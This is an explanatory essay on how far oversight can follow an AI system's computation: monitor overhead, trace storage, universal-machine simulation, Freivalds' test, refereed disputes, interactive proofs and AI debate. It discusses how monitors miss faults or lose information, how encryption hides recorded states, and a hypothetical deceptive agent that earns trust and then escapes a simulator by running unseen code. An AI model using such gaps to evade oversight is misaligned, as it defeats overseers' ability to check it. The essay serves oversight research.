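# How far oversight can follow an AI system's computation step by step

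## What it means to follow a computation and how the cost is counted

Overseeing an AI system's computation means observing, recording or repeating the work the system does between its input and its output. Developers, auditors and regulators want this oversight because a system can reach an acceptable answer through an unacceptable process, and because an agent with access to files, networks and accounts can do damage long before it writes a final answer. A language model works by doing arithmetic on numbers in a computer's memory, and whoever runs the computer can read all of them. But reading them takes time and computing resources, and they are hard to interpret. Computer science studies an idealised version of this problem using universal machines, which can run any program they receive as data.

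### How a language model computes

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. For example, LLaMA 3-70B, an open model from Meta whose dimensions are public, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and about 70 billion parameters (the numbers set by training). The model first turns each token into a vector, here a list of 8,192 numbers, and passes it through 80 layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens and a feed-forward step transforms the vector on its own. Each step adds its result to the vector. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. From the last vector, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, which completes one forward pass. A sampler then draws one token according to these probabilities, the program appends it to the text, and the next forward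 pass begins. Only the sampler is random by design, because the layers perform fixed arithmetic, though their numerical results can differ slightly between machines or software set-ups.

*All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, explains that real systems use a key-value cache to avoid processing the whole text again for every new token, as a naive program would. For each past token, the server keeps the few numbers per layer that later tokens need for attention and discards the other activations. Generation then has two phases. The server first processes the whole prompt in parallel (prefill), then produces one token at a time (decode), since each token depends on the one before.

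The two phases differ greatly in speed. For LLaMA 3-70B on Google's TPU v5e chips, the estimate in How To Scale Your Model is about 19 milliseconds per decode step, or some nine seconds for a reply of 512 tokens. Someone who already has the finished reply can push all 512 tokens through the network in one parallel pass. At two operations per parameter and token, that pass takes about 72 trillion operations, which sixteen of these chips could do in 23 milliseconds at their full rated speed. The examiner of a finished text does roughly the same arithmetic as the original run but waits far less for it. (The comparison flatters the examiner somewhat, because the server spends its nine seconds on some forty requests at once.)

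An agent runs a model in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's software-writing agent. Codex assembles a prompt from instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model outputs either a final message or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. After a tool call, Codex executes the command, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. One request can set off hundreds of tool calls, and each one lengthens the prompt. Once the prompt passes a set length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list that includes an encrypted item representing the earlier conversation, which the user cannot read.

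A step in an agent's run can be a single multiplication, a layer, a forward pass, a model call or a full turn of the agent's loop. Claims that an overseer can follow a system "step by step" mean little until someone specifies the size of the step.

### Recording, reproducing and understanding

An overseer may record a computation's states, reproduce them or understand them, and doing one does not guarantee the others. Recording means saving states as they arise. Reproducing means running the same model on the same inputs and getting the same states or output. This requires the parameters, the exact prompt, the sampler's random draws and the result of every tool call, because a website or file may have changed since the original run. Understanding means being able to explain, in terms a person can use, what the computation does and why it led to this output.

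Suppose LLaMA 3-70B recommends one medicine over another, and a technician repeats every multiplication in that run and matches every digit. The match is strong evidence that this model produced this output from this input, which is very useful if the worry is a swapped model or a forged log. But it doesn't explain why the model recommended that medicine. A researcher may learn something true about the recommendation from the activations of a single layer, without a full record and without rerunning anything.

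*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) names two parts of understanding. *Variable transparency* is an understanding of individual snapshots of the model's state. *Algorithmic transparency* is the ability to reconstruct from those snapshots how the model arrived at its output. The first is possible without the second, just as someone who never learned long division can read every digit of a worked problem without seeing where the next digit comes from.

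The tools of interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside networks, divide in much the same way. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) released a large set of them for Google's Gemma 3 models. Sparse autoencoders describe what a state contains. They rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of many thousands, and a researcher then tries to describe each direction. Transcoders come closer to describing the process. They take the input of a feed-forward step and learn to approximate its output using a similarly small set of directions, and researchers can join transcoders from successive layers into a graph of what contributed to a prediction. Both tools give only approximations. *Gemma Scope 2* acknowledges that sparse autoencoders introduce error and miss features that wider ones catch, and that the field has not agreed on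 how to measure their quality. An overseer who relies on such tools therefore has to judge how good their descriptions are, which is hardly necessary when checking for a digit-by-digit match.

### Monitor, audit and replay

Oversight can also take place at different times, and the timing determines what the overseer can still do about a problem. An overseer can monitor a run while it is happening, audit its records after it ends, or replay it by running the same model on the same inputs and comparing the result with the original.

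*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) defines a monitor in a way that is general enough for most purposes. A monitor consists of a set of internal states, a starting state, a set of possible observations, a rule that moves the monitor from one state to the next on each observation, and a rule that attaches a verdict (or no verdict) to each state. The same monitor can work online, on live events, or offline, on a log, but an offline verdict comes too late to prevent anything in the logged run. AgenticRV, Ferrando's software for attaching monitors to agents, separates events that only report an action from events that hold the action back until the monitors have returned their results. Only events of the second kind allow an action to be blocked. AgenticRV can also feed a recorded run to its monitors. Ferrando calls this replay, but it amounts to an audit because the model does not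 run again.

Ferrando also proves a small proposition that applies to every method of oversight. If two histories look identical in the events a monitor receives but require different verdicts, the monitor cannot be right about both. In one of his tests, an agent needed approval for a particular incident before it could send a report about that incident. With the incident labels, the monitors stopped all six improper reports and allowed both proper ones. Without the labels, approval for one incident was accepted as approval for another, and one of the six improper reports was sent. When the temporal monitor received events from only the reporting tool and not the approvals, it blocked both proper reports. More computation would not have helped in either case, because the necessary information was missing from the record. The test used scripted paths with eight report requests per configuration,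 so it illustrates the proposition but does not give error rates for real agents.

### Overhead, and when it stays bounded

Overhead is what oversight adds, as a share of the cost of the run itself. It comes in four currencies:

- *Computation*: the extra operations, relative to those of the run.
- *Delay*: the extra waiting time. For a chatbot this divides into the time to the first token and the time for each later token.
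- *Storage*: the extra data that someone must keep.
- *Human attention*: the time that people spend reading and judging.

The delay a monitor causes depends on whether the agent has to wait for it, not just on how much computation it adds. A monitor that runs on separate hardware and never makes the agent wait adds computation but almost no delay, while one that must approve each tool call adds its full response time to every call.

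For checks at regular intervals the calculation is short. Let a run have N steps, and let a check cost c times as much as one step and take place every k steps. There are N/k checks, they cost as much as cN/k steps, and the overhead is

(cN/k) / N = c/k.

A check that takes as much computation as two steps, made every hundred steps, adds 2%. *Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training* (Or, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, describes a program that supervises the training of a network and undoes harmful updates. The program's check computes the model's error on 16 fixed examples, while a training step on the paper's image task uses 128. If a training step takes three times as much computation per example as a forward pass, which is the usual rule of thumb, then c, the ratio of a check's computation to a step's, is 16/384, or about 4%. Checking at every step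 would therefore add about 4%, and checking at every tenth step about 0.4%.

Overhead is *bounded* if this ratio does not grow with the length of the run or the size of the model. Bounded overhead can still be expensive. For example, a second model of equal size that reads everything the first one writes has a c of around 1 at any scale, but it may double the total cost.

The ratio c/k stays constant only as long as c does, and c can grow without anyone intending it. Suppose a monitor rereads the whole transcript at every check. If rereading a step takes a fraction a of the compute used for that step, the check after n steps takes as much compute as a·n steps, and the overhead for a run of N steps is about aN/2k. With a at 1% and a check every ten steps, the overhead is 5% for a run of 100 steps and 500% for a run of 10,000. Agents have the same problem with their own growing prompts, and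 Bolin describes the remedy. If the new prompt begins with exactly the text of the old one, the server can reuse its earlier work, and the compute needed for sampling grows linearly with the length of the conversation instead of quadratically. A monitor built on a language model can use the same method, as long as new text is only added to the end of what it has already read.

With a larger k, a fault can run longer before the next check, for up to almost k steps, and a fault that leaves no lasting trace may be missed if it occurs between checks. For an agent that can delete files, these risks matter more than saving a percentage point of computation.

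Human attention is the hardest of the four to keep in proportion to a model's output. At 19 milliseconds per token, a model writes a 2,000-token reply in 38 seconds. A person reading 250 words a minute needs six minutes to read it, at three-quarters of a word per token. The sixteen-chip server in How To Scale Your Model's estimate writes 43 such replies at once. Keeping up with it would take about four hundred readers, or two hundred if real servers reach only half the ideal speed. In practice, people read a sample or whatever an automatic monitor passes on to them, so oversight depends on how well those replies are selected.

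### Storing one vector per layer

Storage looks harmless until one does the multiplication. A minimal trace of LLaMA 3-70B keeps one vector per layer for every token. With 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and 2 bytes per number, that is

80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes,

or about 1.3 MB per token. A 2,000-token reply comes to 2.6 GB. Its text fills perhaps 8 kilobytes, so the trace is some three hundred thousand times as large as the thing it explains. It is also far from complete. McDougall and colleagues take activations from three places in each layer, which would triple the figure, and even that leaves out the attention patterns and the interior of the feed-forward steps.

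Whether this overhead is bounded depends on what it is compared with. Relative to the text, it stays constant as the reply gets longer but grows in proportion to the model's depth times its width. Relative to the arithmetic, it shrinks as models get wider, because doubling the width doubles the trace but roughly quadruples the operations. The trace is only four times as large as the key-value cache, which takes about 0.33 MB per token for this model at the same precision. However, the server can discard the cache once the conversation is over, while an auditor needs the trace to be kept. With 43 replies in progress, the sixteen-chip server would have to write about 3 GB of trace to storage every second, or about 250 terabytes a day.

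Research projects do work at this scale. Google DeepMind (2025) reports storing about 110 petabytes of data to produce Gemma Scope 2. The same space would hold minimal LLaMA traces for 42 million replies of 2,000 tokens. Storing that much is feasible for a large laboratory studying a particular question, but it is a poor plan for routine record-keeping. An overseer who can rely on replaying the computation accurately may prefer to keep the inputs and recompute the activations when needed.

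### Timing a monitor on an agent

Monitoring at the level of tool calls adds much less overhead, though the percentages should be read with care. Ferrando timed AgenticRV on a laptop, using a single-node workflow with no language model. The monitor returned its verdict immediately, so the test measured only the time added by the code around it. The last column below compares the same added time with a five-second model call, which at 19 milliseconds per token produces a reply of about 260 tokens.

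| Set-up | Total time | Added time | Share of the empty workflow | Share of a five-second model call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow alone | 0.22 ms | – | – | – |
| With instrumentation | 0.92 ms | 0.70 ms | 312% | 0.014% |
| With instrumentation and one monitor | 1.33 ms | 1.11 ms | 498% | 0.022% |

The same 1.1 milliseconds is a fivefold addition in one column and an addition of about 0.02% in the other. Ferrando warns against applying the percentages to workflows in which a model or a network takes up most of the time. Further monitors added less time than the first. In a separate test around a single tool, the first monitor added 0.28 milliseconds and all eight together added 0.87. An audit log added about 0.08 milliseconds per operation.

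These figures exclude the monitor's own computation. A fixed rule, such as a list of permitted web addresses, needs almost none. A monitor that is itself a language model and takes half a second to answer would add 10% to the five-second call if the agent had to wait for it. That delay is about 450 times as long as the delay from the instrumentation and the instant monitor together.

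## Theory on simulating a machine step by step

Timings like Ferrando's hold for one laptop and one piece of software. Mathematicians can prove, for idealised computers, how the overhead of following any program grows with the length of its run. The proofs concern universal machines. When a universal machine runs a program one step at a time, it holds the program's entire state in memory between steps, so an overseer could inspect all of it.

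### One simulated step

Alan Turing described the Turing machine in a 1936 paper. It has an unlimited tape of cells with one symbol in each, a head positioned over one cell, and a finite number of internal states. A table of rules determines everything the machine does. Each rule specifies, for a given state and the symbol under the head, what to write, whether to move left or right, and which state comes next. If no rule applies, the machine halts.

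Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, reproduce a six-rule example from a textbook by the computer scientist F. C. Hennie:

| State | Reads | Writes | Moves | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | right | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | right | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | right | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | left | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | right | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | left | 3 |

If this machine starts in state 0 at the left end of a block of 1s, with 0s everywhere else, it erases the first 1, moves to the end of the block, adds a 1 there and comes back. It repeats this forever, so the block moves to the right one cell at a time.

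Hennie's universal machine receives the simulated machine's rules as a string of 0s and 1s, followed by a coded copy of its tape. The six rules take up 94 cells. To simulate the first step, the universal machine copies the current state (0) and the current symbol (1) into a buffer and searches the string for a rule that begins with that pair. The first rule matches, so the universal machine writes a 0 in place of the 1, moves the marker for the head one cell to the right, and records the new state. It then repeats the cycle, and at the start of each one an observer can read the complete state of the simulated machine.

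Each cycle moves the head across the 94 cells at least twice, so one simulated step takes a couple of hundred real steps. This number grows as the block moves away, because the head must travel to the block and back. Once the block is a million cells away, every simulated step takes more than a million real steps.

### The cost of T steps

A separate tape for the rules would remove that journey. But the simulated machine may have several tapes, with heads far apart, and the universal machine has only a fixed number. The University at Buffalo's *CSE491/596 Lecture Wed. 10/4/23* (2023) works through the simplest solution, which packs all the tapes into one. Each cell of the single tape holds a column of symbols, one from each original tape, and dots mark the symbols under the original heads. For every simulated step, the machine sweeps the tape from left to right to find the dots, then back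 again to make the changes. After t steps the tape in use may be about t cells long, so simulating T steps takes on the order of T² steps. For some tasks, such as recognising palindromes, any single-tape method needs quadratic time, although two tapes are enough to recognise palindromes in time proportional to their length.

Hennie and R. E. Stearns published a much faster method in 1966. Their universal machine, which has more than one tape, simulates T steps in at most

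C · T · log T

steps. The constant C depends on the simulated machine's alphabet and on how many states and tapes it has, but not on the length of the input.

The method holds the heads still and slides the contents of the tapes underneath them. Sliding a whole tape by one cell would require copying every symbol on it, which is no better than the sweep. So the simulator divides the cells on either side of the head into zones of 2, 4, 8, 16 cells and so on, and keeps each zone half empty where possible. A slide by one cell then usually disturbs only the smallest zones. When these fill up or empty out, the simulator rearranges a larger zone and restores all the smaller ones to half full. Rearranging a zone of about 1,000 cells takes a few thousand moves, but some 500 steps must pass before that zone needs it again, so it adds only a few moves per step. Doubling a zone's size doubles both the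 moves needed to rearrange it and the steps between rearrangements, so every zone adds only a few moves per step. Since T steps can't reach beyond T cells, about log₂ T zones are enough.

For a trillion steps, the logarithm is about 40. The table assumes a computer that performs a billion steps a second. The values of C are only illustrations.

| Method | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The run itself | 10¹² | 17 minutes |
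| T log T, with C = 1 | 4 × 10¹³ | 11 hours |
| T log T, with C = 100 | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 46 days |
| T² | 10²⁴ | 32 million years |

The overhead factor of the Hennie–Stearns method, C log T, has no upper bound, but it grows very slowly with the length of the run. A run of a trillion steps is a million times as long as a run of a million, yet its overhead factor is only twice as large. The logarithm is partly due to the machine's use of tape. On an idealised machine that can reach any memory cell in one step, as ordinary computers roughly can, a universal program has only a constant overhead factor.

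Theorists usually call a simulation efficient if its running time is polynomial, meaning at most some fixed power of T. The University at Buffalo notes estimate that simulating T steps of a simple random-access computer could take on the order of T⁴ steps on a three-tape Turing machine and T⁸ on a single-tape machine. Both are polynomial, but for T = 1,000 they come to roughly a trillion steps and a trillion trillion steps. An overseer can therefore infer very little about a simulation's running time from a theorem that guarantees only "polynomial overhead".

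The total running time depends on the overseer's check as much as on the simulation. The universal machine already has the current rule available at every step, so a simple check, such as halting before the program writes a forbidden symbol, adds a fixed number of steps to each simulated step. A check that rereads the whole simulated tape at every step can bring the total back to the order of T², however efficient the simulator is.

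### Additive overhead

A stronger result seems at first to make the problem disappear. Dewey (2014), in *Additively efficient universal computers*, considers computers that can imitate any other computer in the same setting for a fixed extra cost. Where the original takes T steps on some input, the imitation takes at most

T + b

steps. The constant b depends on which computer is being imitated, but not on the input or the length of the run. If b is a million, a run of a trillion steps has an overhead of one part in a million, and longer runs have even less.

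Dewey formalises an argument by the physicist David Deutsch that a machine able to build other machines doesn't have to simulate them. It can build the one it needs, pass it the input and let it run, and b is the amount of a resource, such as time or memory, that the building uses. The theorem has two conditions. A whole run must use no more of the resource than the sum of what its parts use, and some machine must be able to build every other one and hand over the input using an amount that doesn't depend on that input. Time and memory plausibly satisfy both. Memory multiplied by the time it is in use fails the second condition, because a long input takes up memory while the machine is being built.

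The paper also gives a working example, a Turing machine with 28 states and five symbols. On this machine, building a computer means writing a program on the tape. The constructor is the five-symbol program `y1yA0`, followed on the tape by a coded version of the target program. To build the program `xAy`, the constructor first writes a row of placeholders to the right of the code. It then decodes the three symbols from right to left, putting each in place. Finally, the machine erases the constructor and the code, moves the head to the first symbol of `xAy` and enters its starting state. It is then in exactly the state it would have been in if it had been started on `xAy` directly.

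The overhead is so small because no simulator is left after the first b steps. From then on, nothing looks up the program's rules for it or compares its state with anything, and nothing can interrupt it. Ordinary computers do something similar when an operating system loads a program into memory and jumps to its first instruction.

Supervision at every step brings back a multiplicative cost. If a check takes c steps and follows every step of the program, the total is

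T + b + cT = (1 + c)T + b.

Checking every step doubles the length of the run even if each check takes only one step. With a fixed limit of a million extra steps, an overseer can check at most a million steps, which is one in a million for a run of a trillion steps. As the run gets longer, the share of steps checked falls towards zero.

It is less certain how far the result extends beyond Turing machines. Dewey proves it for the example machine but offers only plausibility arguments for physical computers. These arguments involve something like a general-purpose factory that can build any device humans could ever build. Dewey acknowledges that no current computer is flexible enough to imitate every other computer with a fixed overhead.

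In 2019, participants in an online discussion of a proposed AI design debated whether universal machines let a program run another program directly instead of simulating it. The design would choose between candidate programs for predicting the world and would favour fast ones. Critics worried that the winner might contain an intelligent agent that predicted accurately until people trusted it and then pursued its own ends. The designer replied that such an agent would be too slow to win, since a general system has to spend many steps simulating each step of a specialised prediction program. One critic countered that the agent could write the prediction program in the machine's own language and pass control to it, with no slowdown. Another participant had thought the same, but now pointed out that some languages offer no way to do this. C, for example, has no instruction for running a string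 of text as a C program at full speed.

The first critic conceded that only some universal machines allow it, but added that a bug could give a program the same power, and that building in just the innermost part of one loop would recover almost all the lost speed. Each side was right about a different kind of machine. If a program can write new instructions and jump to them, as on Dewey's tape, a universal machine loses almost no speed. An overseer who relies on a simulator to check each step needs a machine where the program can't do that, because the jump that saves time also lets the program run steps the overseer can't see.

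### Deciding behaviour in general

Following a run shows what a program does on one input. An overseer often wants a guarantee for all inputs, such as that the program will never print the word "delete". Rice's theorem rules out a general method for this. If a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others don't, then no program can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

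The proof relies on Turing's halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Turing showed that no program can answer this correctly in every case. If one could, someone could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether the second will stop, and then does the opposite. Now suppose a tester could always tell whether a program ever prints "delete". For any program M and input x, we could write a new program that runs M on x with M's output hidden and then prints "delete". The new program prints the word exactly when M stops on x, so the tester would solve the halting problem. Therefore no such tester can exist.

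The theorem assumes a single tester that must give a correct yes or no for every possible program, with no limit on running time or memory. It no longer applies if the tester may sometimes answer "don't know", and people do prove that particular programs are safe. It also doesn't apply to one finite run. We can find out whether a given program prints "delete" on a given input within its first trillion steps by running it for that many steps. Whether it could do so on *any* input within its first hundred steps is also decidable, because the head can visit at most a hundred cells in that time. With two symbols, that leaves at most 2¹⁰⁰ cases, or about 10³⁰, which is too many for anyone to work through.

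A simulator can also block actions that it can't predict. For example, a universal machine can stop a program just before it prints "delete", even though it may be impossible to know in advance whether the program will ever reach that step.

### Shortcuts

You can sometimes work out a program's output without running it. If a program adds up the whole numbers from one to a trillion in a loop, the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the same total in three operations. The time hierarchy theorem, which Hartmanis and Stearns first proved in 1965, limits such shortcuts by showing that machines can solve more problems when given more time. In its standard form, the theorem states that for any reasonable time limit f(n) on inputs of length n, some yes-or-no problem can be solved in about f(n) log f(n) steps but not in substantially fewer than f(n).

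The proof uses a universal machine. Let D be a machine that reads another machine's description, simulates that machine on the description for f(n) steps, and gives the opposite answer. Suppose a much faster machine F always agreed with D. When D reads F's description, padded with irrelevant symbols if it is too short, F is fast enough for D to simulate it to the end. D then gives the opposite of F's answer, which contradicts the assumption that they always agree. The log f(n) in the theorem is the overhead of the Hennie–Stearns simulation that D performs.

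The physicist Seth Lloyd applied the same reasoning to decisions. As Krumm and Müller describe his argument, any general method for predicting what a decision-maker will decide within a time T must sometimes take longer than T. Therefore, no monitor can predict every program's answer before the program reaches it, at least on hardware of the same speed.

But the theorem is a worst-case result about a single method that has to work for all programs. A particular program may still have a shortcut on a particular input, as the adding loop does. Lloyd noted that some deciders are always predictable and that all deciders are predictable some of the time.

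An overseer who checks a finished run doesn't need a shortcut to the answer, because the answer already exists. Repeating the run takes about as long as the run did, or C log T times as long on a universal machine. With a full trace, the overseer can compare each recorded step with the rule that should have produced it. Under suitable conditions, verification can take much less computation than running the program again. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the prover has already done the long computation.

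### Reproducing an output by other means

The adding loop also shows that two programs can give the same answer and have almost nothing else in common. Someone who knows only the formula knows the total but nothing about the loop. Krumm and Müller's paper, written as a contribution to the philosophy of free will, examines how often this can happen.

Krumm and Müller start from Stephen Wolfram's idea of *computational irreducibility*. Kepler's laws predict the orbit of a gas planet well without tracking its molecules. Wolfram proposed that many other systems allow no such simplification, so the only way to predict them is to simulate them in nearly full detail. Krumm and Müller's variant, *computational sourcehood*, doesn't depend on speed. A process is the source of its outputs if any successful attempt to reproduce them must typically contain a nearly exact copy of the process.

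Their example is a cook who remembers his late wife one morning and decides to make an omelette. A computer locked in a safe has scanned his flat the night before and computes the same choice. In judging whether he chose freely, they care about whether the computer had to represent his thoughts of his wife to get the answer. Whether it finishes before or after breakfast seems irrelevant.

They conjecture that universal machines typically have to work in this way, but they don't prove it. Hennie's textbook machine fits the conjecture, because a simple procedure can read off the simulated machine's state at the start of every cycle. But their own counterexamples show how hard it is to state the claim precisely:

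- *A built-in shortcut.* One program laboriously computes a huge prime number, then halts without printing anything. A universal machine can have a special rule that recognises this program and halts at once. So the claim can't hold for every program.
- *A clock.* A machine that only counts steps contains no other computation. Yet a decoder that knows the program and its input can read the count t, run the program for t steps itself and report the state it reaches. By a careless definition, the clock has simulated every program there is.
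- *Encryption.* A universal machine can simulate a program faithfully, step by step, while scrambling every cell of the simulated work tape except those it is using. Its output is normal, but no simple decoder can read the simulated state from its memory.

The paper's last attempt requires the decoder to preserve structure, so that small changes in the simulated state correspond to small changes in the simulating machine. The paper leaves open what "small" should mean, and the conjecture remains unproved.

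For oversight, the counterexamples are more useful than the conjecture. The clock shows that if a decoder can do the computation itself, its success is no evidence that the machine did it. The encrypting machine shows that recording a computation is not enough to understand it, since an overseer could store every state, confirm every transition and still be unable to read most of the simulated tape. The example is far from practical. Krumm and Müller choose a scrambling bit for cell n that takes on the order of 2²ⁿ steps to compute, or about 10¹⁸ steps for cell 30, and the machine must repeat this computation whenever it visits the cell. Their argument that no simple decoder exists is also informal and rests on three stated assumptions.

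Even if the conjecture is true, an overseer can still check a finite run by replaying every step. The conjecture limits people who want the output without going through the process. If the run is encrypted, an overseer who has the original program and its input can run that program on Hennie's ordinary machine and see every state in plain form. This works only because someone wrote the program in a readable form before it was scrambled.

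## Theory on checking a long computation without repeating it

Checking the result of a computation can take far less work than running the computation again. Computer scientists study this with two parties, a prover who claims the result and a verifier who checks it. They usually assume that the prover is powerful and may lie, and that the verifier is weak but can make random choices. If the prover can't predict what the verifier will check, it can't know where an error would go unnoticed.

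### Testing a matrix product

Most of the arithmetic in language models is multiplication of matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose a server multiplies two matrices A and B, each with 8,192 rows and columns, and returns the product C. The standard method takes 8,192³ multiplications of single numbers, or about 550 billion. In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to test the result with far fewer. The verifier draws a random list t of 8,192 zeros and ones, then multiplies B by t, A by the result, and C by t. If C is correct, A(Bt) equals Ct. The test requires three products of a matrix and a vector, according to *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017). That is 3 × 8,192², or about 200 million multiplications, roughly 1/2,700 of the number in the standard method.

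A small case shows how the test can succeed or fail. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the server returns 51 in place of 50. There are four possible lists t:

| t | A(Bt) | Ct | Error found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | no |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | no |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | yes |
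| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | yes |

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains why at least half of the possible lists t expose an error in C. If C has a wrong entry in column k, switching the k-th entry of t between 0 and 1 changes the difference between the two sides, whatever the other entries are, so at most one of the two settings can make the sides equal. Twenty independent tests miss an error with a probability of at most one in a million and still take less than 1% of the original work. In arithmetic over a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements, the verifier can draw the entries of t from the whole field. One test then misses an error with a probability of at most one over the size of the field, according to *Maverick* (2026). The server must commit to C before the verifier draws t, because a server that knew t could return a false C that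 passes.

The test saves work by replacing a large matrix with a single vector, so it saves nothing when B is already a vector. Checking that A times b equals c takes about 8,192² multiplications, and so does computing A times b directly. This is the case at every step when a model generates one token at a time for one user. An auditor with the finished 512-token reply can combine the 512 vectors into one matrix and test them together, with about 1/455 of the arithmetic needed to recompute the products. To check tokens as they appear, a verifier could multiply A by a secret random vector once and reuse the result for every token. Each check would then take some 16,000 multiplications instead of 67 million, but it would be reliable only as long as the server doesn't learn the secret vector.

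### Settling a dispute between two parties

Suppose two companies run the same program for 2⁴⁰ steps, about 1.1 trillion, and report different outputs. A referee could rerun the program, but a referee with enough computing power to do that would not have needed the companies to run it. Canetti and colleagues published a method in 2013 that requires less computation from the referee, and *Verde* (2025) applies it to machine learning. Both companies started from the same state and ended in different ones, so their runs must diverge somewhere. The referee asks each company for a short cryptographic fingerprint of its state halfway through. If the fingerprints match, the runs diverge in the second half, and if they differ, the runs diverge in the first. The referee then repeats the process on that half. After 40 halvings, a single step remains, and the companies agree on the state before it but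 disagree on the state after it. The referee executes this step to see who is wrong.

With 32-byte fingerprints, each company sends only 1,280 bytes during the search. The referee doesn't need a full copy of the state for the last step either, because the companies can build their fingerprints as hash trees. These let them reveal one memory cell and prove, with a few dozen more fingerprints, that it belongs to the state they committed to. The companies do most of the computation. A company that kept no intermediate states must recompute half the run for the first question, a quarter for the second, and so on, or at most one extra run in total.

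The method assumes that at least one company is honest. If both report the same false output, there is no dispute, so the referee never checks the computation. *Refereed Learning* (2025) notes that this assumption makes such protocols simpler and significantly more efficient than those for a single untrusted prover. The method also requires two honest runs to match exactly, which is hard to guarantee for neural networks on ordinary hardware.

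### Proofs from a single prover

A verifier with only one prover can use random questions in place of a second party. In an interactive proof, the verifier and prover exchange messages until the verifier accepts or rejects. An honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true claim, and any prover has only a small probability of convincing it of a false one.

Many of these proofs rely on a technique for checking long sums. For example, the prover might claim that the values of g(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy add up to 11 over the four combinations in which x and y are each 0 or 1.

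1. The prover adds up the two cases of y and sends the result as a formula in x, which is 2 + 7x. The verifier puts in 0 and 1, gets 2 and 9, and confirms that they add up to 11.
2. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 10, for which the formula gives 72. The prover must now show that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = 72.
3. The prover sends g(10, y) as 21 + 30y. For 0 and 1 this gives 21 and 51, which add up to 72.
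4. The verifier picks a random y, say 4, for which the formula gives 141. It computes g(10, 4) itself and also gets 141.

A prover who claims that the sum is 12 has to send a false formula in the first step, such as 2 + 8x. This agrees with the true formula only at x = 0. If the verifier picks any other x, the prover must defend another false sum, which the verifier will very probably detect with its own calculation at the end. With 40 variables the sum has 2⁴⁰ terms, but the verifier needs only 40 rounds and one evaluation of g.

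Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum used this technique to build a *doubly-efficient* interactive proof, in which the honest prover's work is polynomial and the verifier's is much smaller. They treat a computation as a circuit of simple logical gates. The gates become formulas (x AND y becomes xy, and NOT x becomes 1 − x), and the proof works back from the output to the input, one layer of gates at a time. Suppose the input has n bits and the circuit has S gates and depth D, which is the length of the longest chain of gates in which each depends on the one before. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) restates the verifier's work as roughly n plus D times a power of log S. For a trillion gates and a depth of 1,000, the second term would be about 1.6 million if the power were 2. But if nearly every step depends on the previous one, D is close to S and checking the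 computation takes no less work than repeating it.

### When the computation consults an oracle

In the last step of the example, the verifier computed g(10, 4), although the original claim was only about zeros and ones. It could do this because g is a formula. Suppose instead that part of the computation is a question to a person, such as whether a medical study has a clear flaw. The overseer can ask about study 0 or study 1, but there is no study 10 for which the person's judgement would give the value the proof needs. Theorists model such a source as an oracle, which answers questions but can't be inspected to see how it works.

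Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the best-known theorems about proofs are false once computations may consult any oracle. One is that a single prover with unlimited computing power can convince a fast verifier of any result that needs only a polynomial amount of memory. Another is that people can encode solutions to a wide range of problems so that reading three randomly chosen bits gives a meaningful check.

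A proof method *relativises* if it works with any oracle. Searching for the point where two runs diverge relativises, because if the disputed step is an oracle query, the referee can make that query itself.

### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a judge with much less computing power decides between them. In the original theory, an honest debater might need exponentially many steps. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced doubly-efficient debate, which limits an honest debater's work to little more than the task itself requires.

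Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn, and writes a plan for reviewing the literature. Some steps in the plan need human judgement, such as leaving out studies with clear flaws. Debater A carries out the plan and records every step. Debater B looks for a mistake, and the verifier examines only the step B objects to. In the table, which omits constant factors, T is the number of steps, S is the memory the task needs, and l is the length of a question to the human judge.

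| Version | Work of each honest debater | Verifier's work | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| B chooses which half of the run to dispute | T log T | S log T | a constant number |
| B names the mistaken step, with cross-examination | T log T | l log T | a constant number |
| Human answers vary, with cross-examination | K²T log T | K² + l log T | on the order of K² |

Cross-examination means questioning separate copies of a debater that can't see each other's answers. A developer can set this up by removing the earlier messages from the model's input. The copies have difficulty giving consistent answers in support of a lie, and the verifier doesn't have to read the whole transcript.

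When human answers vary, A states a probability for each judgement. For example, A may claim a 75% chance that a rater would find a clear flaw in a particular study. If B objects, raters judge the study, and A wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

K measures how sensitive the final result is to these probabilities. If every probability shifts by a small amount, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most K times as much. Suppose a task succeeds only if all of 1,000 judgements are yes, each with a probability of 99.9%. It succeeds 37% of the time, but only 14% of the time if each probability falls to 99.8%. K is therefore at least 230 and K² more than 50,000, so asking all 1,000 questions would take less work.

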